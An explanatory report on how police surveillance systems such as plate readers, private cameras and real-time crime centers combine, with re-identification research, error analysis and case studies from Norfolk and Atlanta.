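# How separately approved surveillance systems combine, and how the combination can be assessed

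## Which systems are being connected, and what does connecting them mean?

Connected surveillance joins separate sources of information about people, such as street cameras, doorbells, police files and purchased records, so that police can view and search them together. Most of the sources began with a narrow purpose, such as helping a shopkeeper gather evidence against shoplifters or a town recover stolen cars. Vendors now sell platforms, programs for viewing and searching several sources at once. Many police departments run them from a real-time crime center, a unit that brings live video, license plate reads, alerts and records together on one screen. Each source may be acceptable without anyone having judged what police can learn from all of them together.

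### The parts

A license plate reader is a roadside camera with software that reads each passing vehicle's plate and stores it with the time and place. Police own many readers, but the Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers* notes that private individuals and neighborhood associations can also buy them and share the data with police at their discretion. By the end of August 2026, volunteers had mapped more than 137,000 readers across the United States, over 80% of them from one company, Flock Safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026). Software can also turn existing cameras into readers. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024) cites estimates of $15,000 to $20,000 for a new device and as little as $50 per camera for the software. A single reading shows that a car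 passed one place at one time, but not who was driving or where the car went next.

Doorbell and shop cameras record video, and often sound, of a doorstep or a forecourt. The householder or business owns the camera, but the footage is usually stored on a company's cloud server, according to The Marshall Project's *More Police Are Using Your Cameras for Video Evidence*. Each camera covers a few yards of ground and does not identify anyone by name. Police also can't use a camera they don't know about, so Officer Mike Martinez of Rialto, California, was keeping a mental map of the town's private cameras when the news site Context interviewed him in 2023.

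Video analytics is software that analyzes pictures from ordinary cameras. Police or camera owners license it from a vendor. Axon (2025), a maker of police body cameras that also sells a platform named Fusus, lists detection of people, vehicles and anyone crossing a line in the picture. Moore (2026), an Axon product manager, explained in the talk *Axon Fusus & Lightpost* that an officer without a plate number can search for a car's make and model or for shirt colors. The software depends on cameras, and a shirt color fits a great many people. Face recognition compares a face in a picture with a gallery of named photographs, such as mugshots. A vendor typically supplies the software and a government agency the gallery. If the gallery does not contain the person, the program can at best return a lookalike.

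Gunshot detectors use microphones to pick up loud bangs and estimate where they came from. A company usually runs them under contract with a city. They provide a place and a time but no face or vehicle, and the bang may have been a firework. Police mostly own their drones, which film from above until the battery runs out, and somebody has to decide where to send them.

The last two parts are police records and data broker files. Police records hold names, warrants and stolen property. The FBI's National Crime Information Center, the largest shared American collection of this kind, has more than 18 million records in 22 files. These records show whom the police want, but not where that person is. A data broker collects personal records from many sources and sells access to them. A broker's address history doesn't show what is happening on the street now. Thomson Reuters sells a product named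 CLEAR, which school districts can use to check where families live. The company advertises license plate data and "pattern of life information" as part of CLEAR, according to Techdirt's *ALPR Tech Now Preventing Parents From Enrolling Their Kids In School*.

One system often has information that another lacks. A license plate reader records plate numbers without names, and a vehicle registration file lists the name that goes with each plate. The plate number serves as a linking key, a value that lets someone match records from two systems.

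### Three ways to connect them

In the loosest kind of connection, owners keep their recordings and police ask for them. In Lawrence, Kansas, residents and businesses can volunteer their cameras' locations and their contact details, so that officers know whom to approach after a crime nearby, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence police aim to assuage privacy concerns about camera integration program* (2026). Private cameras listed this way are called registered cameras. The registry holds no video, but it saves investigators a good deal of work. Investigators in Orlando used to rely on eyewitnesses and piece information together over days or longer, by the city's own account in Orlando Connect's *Privacy FAQs*. The owner of a registered camera can refuse a request for footage, but refusal matters less when the footage is on a company's server, because police can then take their demand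 to the company.

With a standing feed, police can watch a camera without asking its owner each time. Businesses in Lawrence can buy equipment that lets police view their cameras in real time, within limits the business sets. These are called integrated cameras. Residents there cannot give police a live view. When Context visited Rialto, police had more than 150 live streams from restaurants, gas stations and private residential developments, and they wanted to draw a circle on a map and pull up every camera inside it. Not all of those owners had a free choice, because since 2020 the city's police had required new or remodeled commercial and industrial buildings to register their cameras and allow a live view. Price also explains the spread of live feeds. A Fusus subscription started at under $20,000 a year, while New York City's comparable system cost as much as $40 million to set up.

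In a network search, one query runs over the data of many agencies or camera owners at once. Plate readers are the main example. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, most agencies share their plate data broadly, often into a nationwide pool, and outsiders commonly search a single city's system hundreds of thousands of times a month. The US Drug Enforcement Administration runs an older national program that draws on readers belonging to federal, state, local and tribal agencies under written agreements.

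These arrangements differ most in how many people must agree before an officer sees the data. A request needs the owner's consent each time, or a court order. A standing feed needs the owner's consent only once, perhaps years earlier. In a network search, the officer may work several states away, and the town that installed the cameras has no role beyond the sharing setting it chose at the start. Requests took time, which limited how many people police could look into, but that limit was never a written safeguard and can disappear without a repeal.

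### Collecting a record and searching it later

Collection happens when a plate reader photographs a car. A search happens when an officer types in a plate, perhaps weeks later, and gets back the places where readers have photographed that car. In between, an agency or vendor keeps the record. The retention period is how long it does so before deleting the record.

Police also use plate readers in a way that needs almost no stored history. Agencies load hot lists of plates that police already want, and the system checks each passing car against them and alerts an officer to a match. The FBI refreshes its list twice a day, and an officer must confirm that a match is accurate and current before making an arrest. A later search, by contrast, depends on stored records. If police become interested in someone on Friday, they can look up where that person drove on Monday, because the system has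 already stored that record along with everybody else's. EFF's *Automated License Plate Readers* notes that with enough stored reads, police can infer where a driver lives or works.

The Congressional Research Service reports that retention and searchability have drawn the most scrutiny. Two bills before the US Congress in 2026 show why it helps to distinguish collecting data from searching it. H.R. 9800 would limit collection by barring federal agencies from deploying or using systems that track individuals, including plate readers, and by barring states and towns from spending federal money on them. H.R. 9716 would leave local cameras in place but require federal officers to get a judge's warrant before they look at the data. EFF (2026) opposes mass collection altogether but asks for strict limits as long as it exists.

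The ability to search footage can also grow while collection stays the same. An officer used to need an hour to watch an hour of shop footage. Analytics that find every red shirt in that footage make it more like a database.

### Aggregation and function creep

People use two complaints about such systems almost interchangeably, but the two call for different remedies. One is capability aggregation, which means that joining systems lets someone learn more than each system yields alone. For example, each lender knows how a customer repays one loan, while a credit bureau has the records of all the customer's loans and can see when that person is becoming unable to repay their debts. The lenders and the bureau are still judging credit, as they set out to do.

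Function creep is the use of a system for purposes other than those for which it was approved, and it can happen without connecting that system to another. For example, an employer installs card readers to keep strangers out of the building and a year later uses the door log to check who came in late. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in what a data-processing system is properly there to do, one that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Because each step looks like more of the same, the new purpose never gets the debate it deserves. An essay from the AI Now Institute treats repurposing as the way algorithmic systems normally work, rather than the exception it is usually taken to be. Police technology has also been repurposed without being connected to other systems. Techdirt recounts how gunshot microphones came to be used to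 listen for screams, and EFF describes police running plate-reader searches to check whether schoolchildren live in the right district.

Function creep and the linking of systems overlap often enough that some definitions treat them as one. *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch government study, says that linking systems built for different functions is itself function creep. But a rule that confines a platform to serious crime would address the school checks without limiting what police can newly learn about a robbery suspect, or about the forty other people whose cars passed the same corner. To limit that, the rules would have to restrict the linking itself or shorten the retention period.

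Privacy scholars described the problem of aggregation, the combining of facts about a person, well before the current platforms existed. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2005) sorts privacy problems by the stage at which they arise, from collection through processing to disclosure and intrusion. It puts aggregation under processing, so the harm can arise even when every act of collection was lawful and harmless. *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (Solove, 2007) applies this point to people who see no harm in surveillance of innocent conduct. They may not mind anyone knowing a given fact about them, but the facts in combination can reveal something they would very much want to conceal. Solove distinguishes aggregation from identification, which ties records to an actual person, as the Open Rights Group's digest, also titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, explains.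 A year of reads for one license plate involves heavy aggregation but weak identification, while a checkpoint where guards demand papers and keep no files involves strong identification but little aggregation, and joined systems can combine heavy aggregation with strong identification.

American law has at times recognized the harm. In a 1989 case about access to FBI criminal histories, the Supreme Court found a privacy interest in the compiled file even though its contents were scattered through public courthouse records. *Against Privacy Essentialism* (Solove, 2026) describes that decision as a rare exception until the Court's 2018 *Carpenter* ruling on location records. *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (Angel and Calo, 2024) objects that the taxonomy provides no test for what counts as a privacy problem. But its examples of overreach are algorithmic manipulation and information-based discrimination,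 and the case for treating aggregation as a privacy problem does not depend on whether that objection is right.

Solove explains why the person on file is worse off. In their 2000 paper *The Surveillant Assemblage*, the sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson explained how such a file comes to exist without anyone planning it. They argued that separate systems were converging. Each system separates people from the places where they live and turns them into streams of data. Others then combine the streams into "data doubles", which officials and companies can examine in place of the person. The combined system spreads sideways, like a plant with underground stems, and has no center to switch off. Eneman, Ljungberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Ontological Shift in Surveillance*, credit the paper with moving the field beyond metaphors taken from Orwell and Foucault. The systems may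 not collect data on everyone equally. Nia Sadler, who campaigned against Fusus in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, told Context that the city's cameras cluster where Black residents live.

Martinez, the Rialto officer, sees no problem because, in his view, nobody has a right to privacy in the public places the cameras cover. Albert Fox Cahn, who founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project in New York, argues that Fusus combines individually constitutional tools into unconstitutional tracking. Martinez is talking about a camera and Cahn about a network, so both could be right. Most approvals also concern individual tools. The closest thing to a decision on the network is a council's vote on the platform, which councils sometimes reject, as Columbia, Missouri, did in late 2022. In Asheville, North Carolina, the chair of the council's public safety committee voted yes after being assured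 that the platform would not use face recognition. That assurance covered only one feature of one product, and Axon advertises a growing library of analytics that it updates remotely after the sale. Elsewhere, a town bought plate readers, a shopkeeper agreed to a live feed, and a police department subscribed to a data broker's service. Each may have approved its own part carefully, but nobody was asked to approve the combined system, and nobody did.

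## How can joining weak records reveal what none of them shows alone?

Joining surveillance systems extends what police can learn in five ways. They see more of each journey (coverage), attach names to what they see (identity), look back at events from before they had a suspect (time), work out habits and relationships that no camera photographed (inference), and do all this cheaply enough to make it routine (cost). This section uses an invented city with 200,000 cars to quantify some of these gains and the mistakes that come with them.

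### Coverage

Suppose plate readers on the city's main roads catch 30% of car trips, shop cameras catch 20%, and cameras at apartment complexes catch 25%, each independently of the others. A trip escapes all three with probability 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, so the joined systems catch 58% of trips. Police would then see part of most trips, rather than the 30% they see with the readers alone, although a single sighting doesn't show the rest of the journey.

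This multiplication is correct only if the systems miss trips independently. If they all stood along one avenue, the drivers recorded by the shops and apartments could already be among the readers' 30%, and joining the records would add no coverage. If no trip passed two of the systems, coverage would reach 75%. Where a city falls in that range depends on where the cameras stand, and police choose the sites for their own cameras. In Norfolk, Virginia, two drivers are suing over the city's 175 plate readers. Their lawyers' *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) argues one side's case, but it cites the police's own account that a captain picked the sites so that suspects could not easily drive around the readers. Norfolk also plans 65 video cameras in roughly the same areas as the readers. Cameras placed that way add little coverage, but video may show who got out of a car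 whose plate a reader caught.

### Identity

An officer can follow a named owner's car around town by using the plate number to match a plate reader's records with the registration file. Less obvious details can also link records. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* describes how, in 1997, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the Governor of Massachusetts's medical data in a supposedly anonymous dataset by using his ZIP code, gender and date of birth. Thousands of people share a ZIP code or a birthday, but very few share all three details.

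Police often start without a key and have to assemble one from weak clues. Suppose somebody burgles two houses in the invented city, one on Elm Street and one on Oak Street. A neighbor saw a white pickup with a roof rack, a description that fits 1 car in 100. A camera on Elm Street recorded 1 in 200 of the city's cars around the time of the burglary there, and a camera on Oak Street recorded 1 in 50 around the time of the other. The city has 200,000 cars, so the clues taken alone leave 2,000, 1,000 and 4,000 of them. The probability that a car fits all three by chance is 1 in 100 × 200 × 50 = 1,000,000, so the expected number of chance matches is 0.2. If the burglar's pickup is in the data, there is about an 82% chance that no other car fits all three clues.

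If the burglar's car is not in the data, perhaps because it had a different owner's plates or the neighbor got the color wrong, the same search will still turn up at least one innocent car about 18% of the time, and on the officer's screen that result will look the same as a correct match.

The same calculation can be done in bits. One bit of information halves a list of candidates, so singling out one car among 200,000 takes log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. The description of the pickup supplies 6.6 bits, Elm Street 7.6 and Oak Street 5.6. The unrounded figures add up to 19.9. The surplus of 2.3 bits corresponds to the 0.2 chance matches, because 2 to the power of −2.3 is about 0.2. Because bits add, an analyst can list what each system contributes and see when the total passes the number needed to single someone out.

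The bits add only if the clues are independent, however. Suppose Elm Street and Oak Street lie on the same commuter route, and half the cars that passed one camera also passed the other. The pickup's description and the Elm Street camera leave 10 cars. The Oak Street camera removes only half of these, so it supplies 1 bit instead of the 5.6 in the simple sum. The total is then 15.3 bits, which is too few to single out one driver, and 5 innocent drivers fit every clue. An officer who multiplied the fractions anyway would expect one innocent match in every five searches instead of about five in each search.

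Record-matching software uses a more careful version of this arithmetic. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* describes a method that starts with the odds that two files belong to the same person and updates them after comparing each identifier. Agreement on a common surname such as Smith counts for less than agreement on a rare one, and names that sound alike count for less than an exact match. The program accepts a match only when the result passes set thresholds, which a detective comparing camera footage by eye does not have.

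Records can sometimes still be linked after names and plates are removed. Traffic researchers often replace each plate with a hash, a scrambled code that is hard to turn back into the plate. But the same car gets the same code at every plate reader, so *A City-Scale Dataset of Traffic Flows, Travel Times, and Urban Context* (2026) could use the codes to reconstruct individual trips. Its method therefore keeps the codes only for a limited time, such as one day, and releases hourly totals. *City-Scale Holographic Traffic Flow Data based on Vehicular Trajectory Resampling* (2021) limits the release of its plate records because somebody with parking lot data could work out who the drivers were.

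### How few places and times single out one person

In the burglary example, two places and times provided most of the identifying information. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how distinctive such points are in real life. They used 15 months of mobile phone data from 2006 and 2007, covering about 1.5 million people in a small European country. The data had no names, only the hour and the antenna that a phone had used. For 95% of people, knowing four of these points was enough to single out one trace in the whole dataset, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Unique in the crowd*, a summary of the study.

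Critics replied that 1.5 million people is a small population. One of them, El Emam, extrapolated from a later study and estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested that objection on three months of phone records from 1 million people. They found that uniqueness fell slowly as the sample grew. At the full million, two points singled out 69% of people, three points 93% and four points 98%. When they applied El Emam's method to a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but the true figure was about 70%.

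For larger populations they had to rely on a statistical model, which put the share at 93% for four points among 60 million people. They also proved a much weaker lower bound of 22%, which rises to 87% with five points. The proof assumes that people move independently of one another. Couples who drive everywhere together don't, but they probably have little effect on a national figure. Even if the 93% estimate is well off, the critics' conclusion would still not hold, because 22% is far above 1%.

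Other data give lower figures. In phone records from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and adding more points raised the share only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019), a survey, reports uniqueness of up to 95% for travel features such as speed and distance, though results varied widely between datasets. How often people use their phones affects the result, because a phone that rarely connects leaves few points to match.

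Plate readers produce the same kind of trace. Gao, Sun and Cai (2019), in *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces*, studied a month of reads from Guangzhou, China, covering 260 million records of 14 million vehicles at 516 reader sites. Comparing every car with every other would have taken too much computing, so they drew a sample of 100,000 vehicles. Five records singled out about 90% of the sample, even when the times were blurred to half a day. The figure would be lower for all 14 million, because they found that the number of cars sharing a given record grows in proportion to the number of cars in the data. But the sample is close in size to the invented city. The study also supports the warning about Elm Street and Oak Street. Consecutive reads singled out fewer vehicles than reads scattered through the month, because cars on the same road tend to pass the next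 reader together.

A unique trace still has no name attached. To link it to a person, somebody has to know a few places and times from another source, such as a receipt, a social media post or a crime report, and police have plenty of those. Flock Safety advertises a "multiple locations search", according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The research on uniqueness explains why searching by location can be so productive for a detective with four burglary scenes. Police can also start with a known person and use places and times from that person's life to find their unnamed trace.

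### Time

Police can search past events with one system's records, and joining several systems helps because they keep records for different lengths of time. Norfolk keeps plate reads for 21 days and video for 3 to 30 days, depending on the camera. Searching days of video from thousands of cameras is slow, but an investigator can use a plate read to identify the street and the few minutes to check, then save that footage before the system deletes it. Norfolk officers have used plate reads to follow a suspect to a neighborhood and then nearby video to find the house.

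Joining also makes it harder to say how long a record lasts, because that depends on which copy is kept longest. Norfolk cut its retention period from 30 days to 21 in July 2025 to comply with a new state law, but the city does not apply the limit to data that officers download. An officer with a permitted purpose can download a car's reads every three weeks and build up a history that the plate reader system no longer contains.

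### Inference

Police can also draw conclusions that no single record contains. Flock sells several functions for this, and Norfolk's case shows how they work.

Flock Safety's *Vehicle Fingerprint* function records a car's appearance. A product sheet lists body type, make, color, decals, bumper stickers and accessories, and the description stays searchable for up to 30 days, even if the plate is missing or covered. *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (Hively, 2026) adds damage and aftermarket wheels to the list. These details make it possible to link records by a car's appearance. A dented door and an unusual sticker can provide more identifying information than make and color, and the sticker may also reveal the owner's politics or church.

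*Convoy Analysis* finds cars that plate readers have recorded at the same places, around the same times, on several occasions. Police use it to look for a suspect's associates, so a person can come to their attention without being suspected of anything. Its weakness, again, is that the coincidences may not be independent. Two strangers who commute along the same road at the same hour will repeatedly be recorded together, so a coincidence on Monday makes another on Tuesday more likely.

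*Vehicle Journey Map* plots every sighting of a car over the last 30 days. Since most people sleep at home and many return to the same workplace, the map often shows where the driver lives and works. Either location alone is a weak identifier. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* cites a study of US census data in which about 20 people, on average, shared a home or work location, but the pair of locations was unique for 5% of people. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a finding that, where home and work addresses are available, the two phone towers a person uses most could identify up to 35% of a network's users. Both figures are minorities, but they are based on two locations alone, without the car's plate.

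*Real-Time Routing* uses past reads to estimate which way a car will probably go after it passes a reader. A Flock employee has also demonstrated software that reconstructs and "predicts" a route from successive sightings. But the company's witness in the Norfolk case assumed that an officer who had worked in the area would probably know better than the software where cars normally go. Officers can also do convoy and route analysis by hand. In *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier also notes that this kind of search is older than AI and that he described it in a 2014 book.

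The Norfolk drivers' lawyers hired Andrew Wheeler, a crime analyst, to show what an officer could deduce. On one day, readers in the region recorded one of the drivers, Crystal Arrington, 14 times. One recorded her heading into her father's neighborhood, and about an hour later she was heading out again. Wheeler inferred when she had visited her father and for how long. No camera had recorded a visit, and the inference depends on knowing where her father lives. The city's expert called Wheeler's conclusions speculative, and Wheeler agreed that they were not certain. Arrington could have been at a pharmacy, for example. But an investigator rarely needs certainty to decide whom to question. Gaps between reads can also help. If a car enters an area ringed by readers and none of them records it leaving, it is probably still there.

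With weeks of plate reads, software can also learn a person's travel routine and detect departures from it. *Routine pattern discovery and anomaly detection in individual travel behavior* (2020) did this with four weeks of reads from 2,200 vehicles in Guangzhou. Once the routine is known, a detour can seem significant. Flock has been testing a tool named OS Investigate that searches by patterns of movement, without a plate, a name or a crime to start from, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. It can also connect vehicle scans with case files and commercial identity databases. An officer could use it to find a possible witness's name, home address, relatives and friends, according to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*. One query would then both draw inferences from movements and identify the people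 involved.

### Cost

Police have always been able to follow a car, but they seldom did so for long because following one driver for a day takes several officers. Norfolk pays $2,500 per plate reader per year, or $437,500 for all 175. Soyfer and Frommer calculate that posting an officer at every site around the clock would take 525 entry-level officers and cost more than $32 million a year. Their figure is if anything too low, since it allows for no days off. Officers can do things a camera can't, such as stop a fight, but nobody would hire 525 people to write down plates, so this sort of watching did not exist until it became cheap.

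Joining records also reduces the work of searching them. Flock Safety describes a case in which investigators combined plate reads with an apartment building's video to find a kidnapped child. The joined data showed a vehicle's color and visible damage, and police found the child within hours, when checking every vehicle by hand could have taken days. The company is promoting its own product, but the time saved is plausible, and it matters a great deal in a kidnapping. Every other search becomes easier too. Norfolk officers searched their plate reader system more than 230,000 times in roughly its first two years, and no police department would have attempted that many searches on foot.

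### How errors travel

Every join passes on the mistakes in the records it connects. Suppose an officer uses a plate read to find a driver's address. The plate reader must have read the plate correctly, the registration file must be up to date, the owner must have been driving, and the data broker must have the right address. If each of these holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the officer will find the right person at the right address about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With ten such links, that would fall to about 60%. The officer sees only a name and an address on the screen, with no indication of how many steps led there.

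Joining records can also catch errors. A chain of records fails if any link is wrong, but a fact confirmed by two independent records is wrong only if both are. If a plate read and a video are each wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one case in 400. This protection is lost when one source copies another. A broker who copied an address from the registration file will repeat any mistake in it, and an officer may take the agreement for confirmation.

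Face recognition produces more false matches as the gallery grows, because larger galleries contain more lookalikes. Suppose the software wrongly matches 1 face in 10,000. Searching 20,000 photographs then produces 2 false candidates on average, and searching a million produces 100. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* explains that brain scans show the same effect, since it is harder, all else being equal, to pick the right person out of a larger group. Checking the candidates against another system usually helps by removing most of them, but it can make an error look more convincing. Suppose 20 of the 100 lookalikes drive in the invented city, and 1 car in 50 passed the crime scene that evening. The chance that at least one of the 20 passed it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If one did, police would have a face match and a plate read that point to the same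 innocent person.

Searches for suspicious patterns also go wrong because they start with everybody. If 20 of the city's 200,000 cars carry drugs, and software flags 90% of those cars but only 1% of the others, it will flag 18 couriers and about 2,000 innocent drivers. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged drivers are couriers, even though both rates make the software look accurate. Innocent drivers can be flagged because a long holiday drive can look the same as a drug run on a map of camera records. Grace Knowles, a driver from northern Virginia, may have experienced this kind of error in 2025. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Knowles told the ACLU an officer stopped her on a road trip between Louisiana and Florida, at first for staying too long in the left lane. She said he later told her that a scan of her plate had revealed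 "suspicious travel patterns" and showed her a map of where cameras had recorded her car.

### Is "emergent" the right word?

The result of joining records is emergent in the sense that the whole has a property its parts lack, since no single camera can show when Arrington visited her father. Most of the gain is predictable, though, even if the word "emergent" suggests otherwise. The 58% coverage in the invented city follows from three numbers and an assumption about overlap, all of which a planner could check before buying anything.

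Flock calculated how many license plate readers Norfolk needed for the coverage that police wanted, and the department added readers as money became available. The drivers' expert, a mathematics professor, later simulated more than 15,000 routes through the city and found that 79% passed at least one reader. For 55% of the routes, police could have reconstructed part of the journey between the first and last sighting. He used road data and the transport authority's planning data, so someone could have run much the same simulation before any readers were installed. Uniqueness can also be predicted. Farzanehfar and colleagues reproduced the measured values with a model that uses only a map of antennas and three overall distributions: when people use their phones, how often they visit each place, and how many records each person leaves. To estimate how much joining two databases would help identify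 people, an official could start by checking which columns they have in common. Retention periods and prices are in the contracts.

Norfolk police ended up with access to 43 more readers in the city, belonging to owners such as the public housing authority, a university, Home Depot and Lowe's. Nobody could have listed all of these at the start, but police could have redone the coverage calculation each time a new owner joined. They could not have predicted new inferences this way, because a vendor can write new software for records that police already have. When Norfolk signed its five-year agreement in January 2023, the city could have worked out roughly how many trips its readers would record, but it had no way to calculate what someone could later deduce from those records.

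## How does a real-time crime center join separate systems, and what has it achieved?

Police do most of this joining in real-time crime centers. The New York Police Department opened the first one in 2005, and a center today can be a room full of screens or a single laptop, according to Moore, the Axon product manager, whose full talk is in Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026). Analysts watch cameras less than the screens suggest. In 2025, analysts at a center shared by three police agencies in Tallahassee, Florida, reviewed 68,422 plate reader alerts and looked up people or vehicles about 48,000 times, but logged only 233 hours of camera surveillance, according to *Addressing Violence and Gun Crime in Tallahassee and Leon County, Florida* (Stults, Brancale and colleagues, 2026).

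### From New York to small towns

In 2012 New York City and Microsoft launched the Domain Awareness System, and in 2016 Detroit launched Project Green Light with Motorola. Both link public cameras with private ones, and in Detroit police can watch the cameras of participating businesses live. Smaller places could rarely afford a similar system until Fusus, a Georgia company founded in 2019, began to sell what it calls a "real-time crime center in the cloud". EFF found in 2023 that police departments typically paid $50,000 to $150,000 a year, well above the starting price mentioned earlier. Axon invested in Fusus in 2022 and bought it in February 2024, when more than 250 cities and counties were using its system. EFF counted about 80 American real-time crime centers in 2020 and 143 in 2023. That is still under 1% of police agencies, and only 12% of the larger ones, according to an overview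 in Police1.

A town may add the platform to an existing contract. Lawrence, Kansas, began buying body cameras and software from Axon in 2019. In 2024 its commissioners approved a consolidated contract that added Fusus and will cost about $3.2 million through January 2029. By then the city had more than 100 terabytes of evidence in Axon's storage, and the commissioners' agenda called the work of moving it elsewhere "overwhelming", according to The Lawrence Times' *Experts warn of expanding surveillance as Lawrence police adopt camera integration system*. Beryl Lipton, an EFF researcher, told the paper that Axon tries to make leaving too expensive for customers. A police sergeant replied that the department had researched each product before buying it. Both can be true, since a department can choose every product on its merits and still find that the company storing its evidence offers the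 next one at the lowest price.

### Inside Axon Fusus

The platform starts with the Fusus core, a box that fits in the palm of a hand. A shop or school plugs it into the network that its cameras already use. The box collects the video through a standard protocol that most camera brands support, and sends it encrypted to Axon's cloud storage. It can also run video analytics, which gives older cameras new abilities. Each police department that signs up receives a number of boxes to give away, and Moore said that gas stations and convenience stores with a lot of crime are typical recipients.

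Cameras connected this way are the integrated cameras described earlier. Registered cameras need no box. The owner of an integrated camera signs an agreement with police and chooses when they may watch. In Orlando, a school can choose to allow live viewing only after someone presses a panic button in a phone app, and Orlando Connect assures owners that neither police nor Axon can override their settings remotely. In Cobb County, Georgia, however, police have continual access to a camera once its owner has integrated it, according to StateScoop's *Police real-time crime centers are becoming data powerhouses*.

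The owner's permission protects the owner, but EFF objects that the people filmed have no say, and that police can use privately owned cameras without having to write their own rules for keeping and deleting footage. Moore answered that Fusus deletes video on the schedule local rules require. Cobb County keeps about a week of footage. The number of cameras can rise quickly without any new public decision. Atlanta police reported 5,798 integrated and 3,166 registered cameras in June 2022, and about a year later the city's website listed 15,329 integrated and 16,226 registered.

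Police see the cameras on a map together with officers' body cameras, drones, plate readers and gunshot alerts. An alert can open the cameras around it. Police in the Bahamas described how they used such a system after a shooting in 2024. In their account, the gunshot system raised an alert on the map, and an analyst opened the cameras within a mile. One showed a white Honda running a red light behind the victim's car. The analyst read the Honda's plate and sent a photograph to officers' phones, and police arrested a suspect within an hour or two.

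Officers can search the plate reads for a car's past locations, or put its plate on a hot list and wait for an alert. Fusus also allows video searches by car model or clothing color. According to Context, a training document for Atlanta police shows how to set a standing alert for anyone wearing a given color or holding a bag. Police in Elizabeth, New Jersey, added software that predicts where crime will occur, and officers used its predictions to decide which cameras to open.

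Police used most of these functions in a hit-and-run case that Moore described from Axon's own trial of its plate reader. The victims gave officers a picture of the car that hit them. Officers put its plate on the hot list and checked a traffic camera to confirm the collision. They then searched past plate reads for the car's latest location and opened another traffic camera nearby, which showed the car turning into a parking lot. Police sent officers there and watched the arrest through a body camera. The process took 20 minutes, and police also found $80,000 worth of drugs. Joining the systems saved time and also avoided an error, because the driver was not the car's registered owner and the registration file alone would have led police to the wrong person. Axon chose the example, and it would be expected to pick one that went well.

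Axon says Fusus does not use face recognition. StateScoop reported that the platform could integrate with it, but Orlando Connect denies this. A crime center can also use face recognition without running it through the platform. Miami's center has face recognition, and analysts in Tallahassee ran 637 face searches in 2025. Cobb County signed a contract with the face recognition company Clearview AI. After residents objected to its use on live video, the county wrote a policy that keeps it out of the crime center. The two systems are separated there by a local policy, which the police department could change without buying anything.

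### Norfolk's growth by small steps

Norfolk's camera network became one of Virginia's largest through a series of decisions that each concerned only a few more cameras or another camera owner. Soyfer and Frommer, the lawyers for the two drivers suing the city, trace these decisions through the city's emails, contracts and testimony.

In 2022 a police executive decided to rent 20 plate readers. A captain chose the sites by mapping violent crime and calls for service, and added others at the roads into and out of the city. When money ran short, the department kept the coverage it wanted and looked for more funding, and Flock Safety pointed it to grants. By January 2023 the order had grown to 172 readers, the most any jurisdiction in Virginia had bought at the time. City officials and officers kept asking for more. The department found money for four more to fill a gap, and three of those are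 active, bringing the current total to 175.

Other organizations bought the 43 additional license plate readers that Norfolk police can search. A police executive helped the city's housing authority acquire readers and gave Norfolk State University information about Flock. The university later bought its own readers and shared access with the police. Flock arranged access to readers at Home Depot and Lowe's stores at no cost to the police. It also suggested that the department could add more for free by advertising the product to businesses and homeowner associations.

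The city's crime center combines all this with thousands of city-owned and private video cameras and with state and city traffic cameras. One officer testified in a state court that he had used plate reads to reconstruct a suspect's route and disprove the man's account of it.

According to the brief, Norfolk's police chief first spoke to the city council about the readers in May 2023, four months after the department signed for 172 of them. He told a councilmember that drivers could hardly go far in Norfolk without passing a camera. Over four weeks in spring 2025, the readers recorded about 41 million passing vehicles. A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the system is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, and the drivers have appealed.

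### The Atlanta manhunt

On May 3, 2023, a gunman killed one person and wounded four at a hospital in Midtown Atlanta, then fled. *Protect life in real time* (2024), in which Axon also announced its purchase of Fusus, gives the vendor's account of the manhunt. The first call came at 12:08 p.m., and about 22 minutes later Atlanta's crime center alerted officers to the suspect. Integrated cameras showed that he had stolen an unattended vehicle from a gas station. Police used state transportation cameras and Flock plate readers to follow it to an area near a condominium complex more than 10 miles away. Atlanta and Cobb County officers arrested him there within eight hours of the first call.

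The search depended on video that linked the man to a vehicle, because plate readers cannot find someone on foot in a metropolitan area of about 6 million people. Officers could then look for the vehicle using state-owned cameras and plate readers owned by others.

Atlanta's police chief, Darin Schierbaum, wrote the next day that the camera system had been "vital" for identifying, locating and arresting the suspect. Cobb County's chief, Stuart VanHoozer, said that police would probably not have succeeded four years earlier, but that technology does no good without determined people. Axon chose both statements, and both departments were its customers. StateScoop's reporting gives Axon's account some independent support. It found that Cobb County's center had used Fusus since September 2021 and that the transportation department owned most of the center's 500 integrated cameras, which fits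 the sources Axon lists but does not confirm its timings. Axon also doesn't explain why an arrest took nearly eight hours when the center had a lead within 22 minutes. The case is therefore better evidence that joined systems can produce a lead quickly than that they shortened the manhunt.

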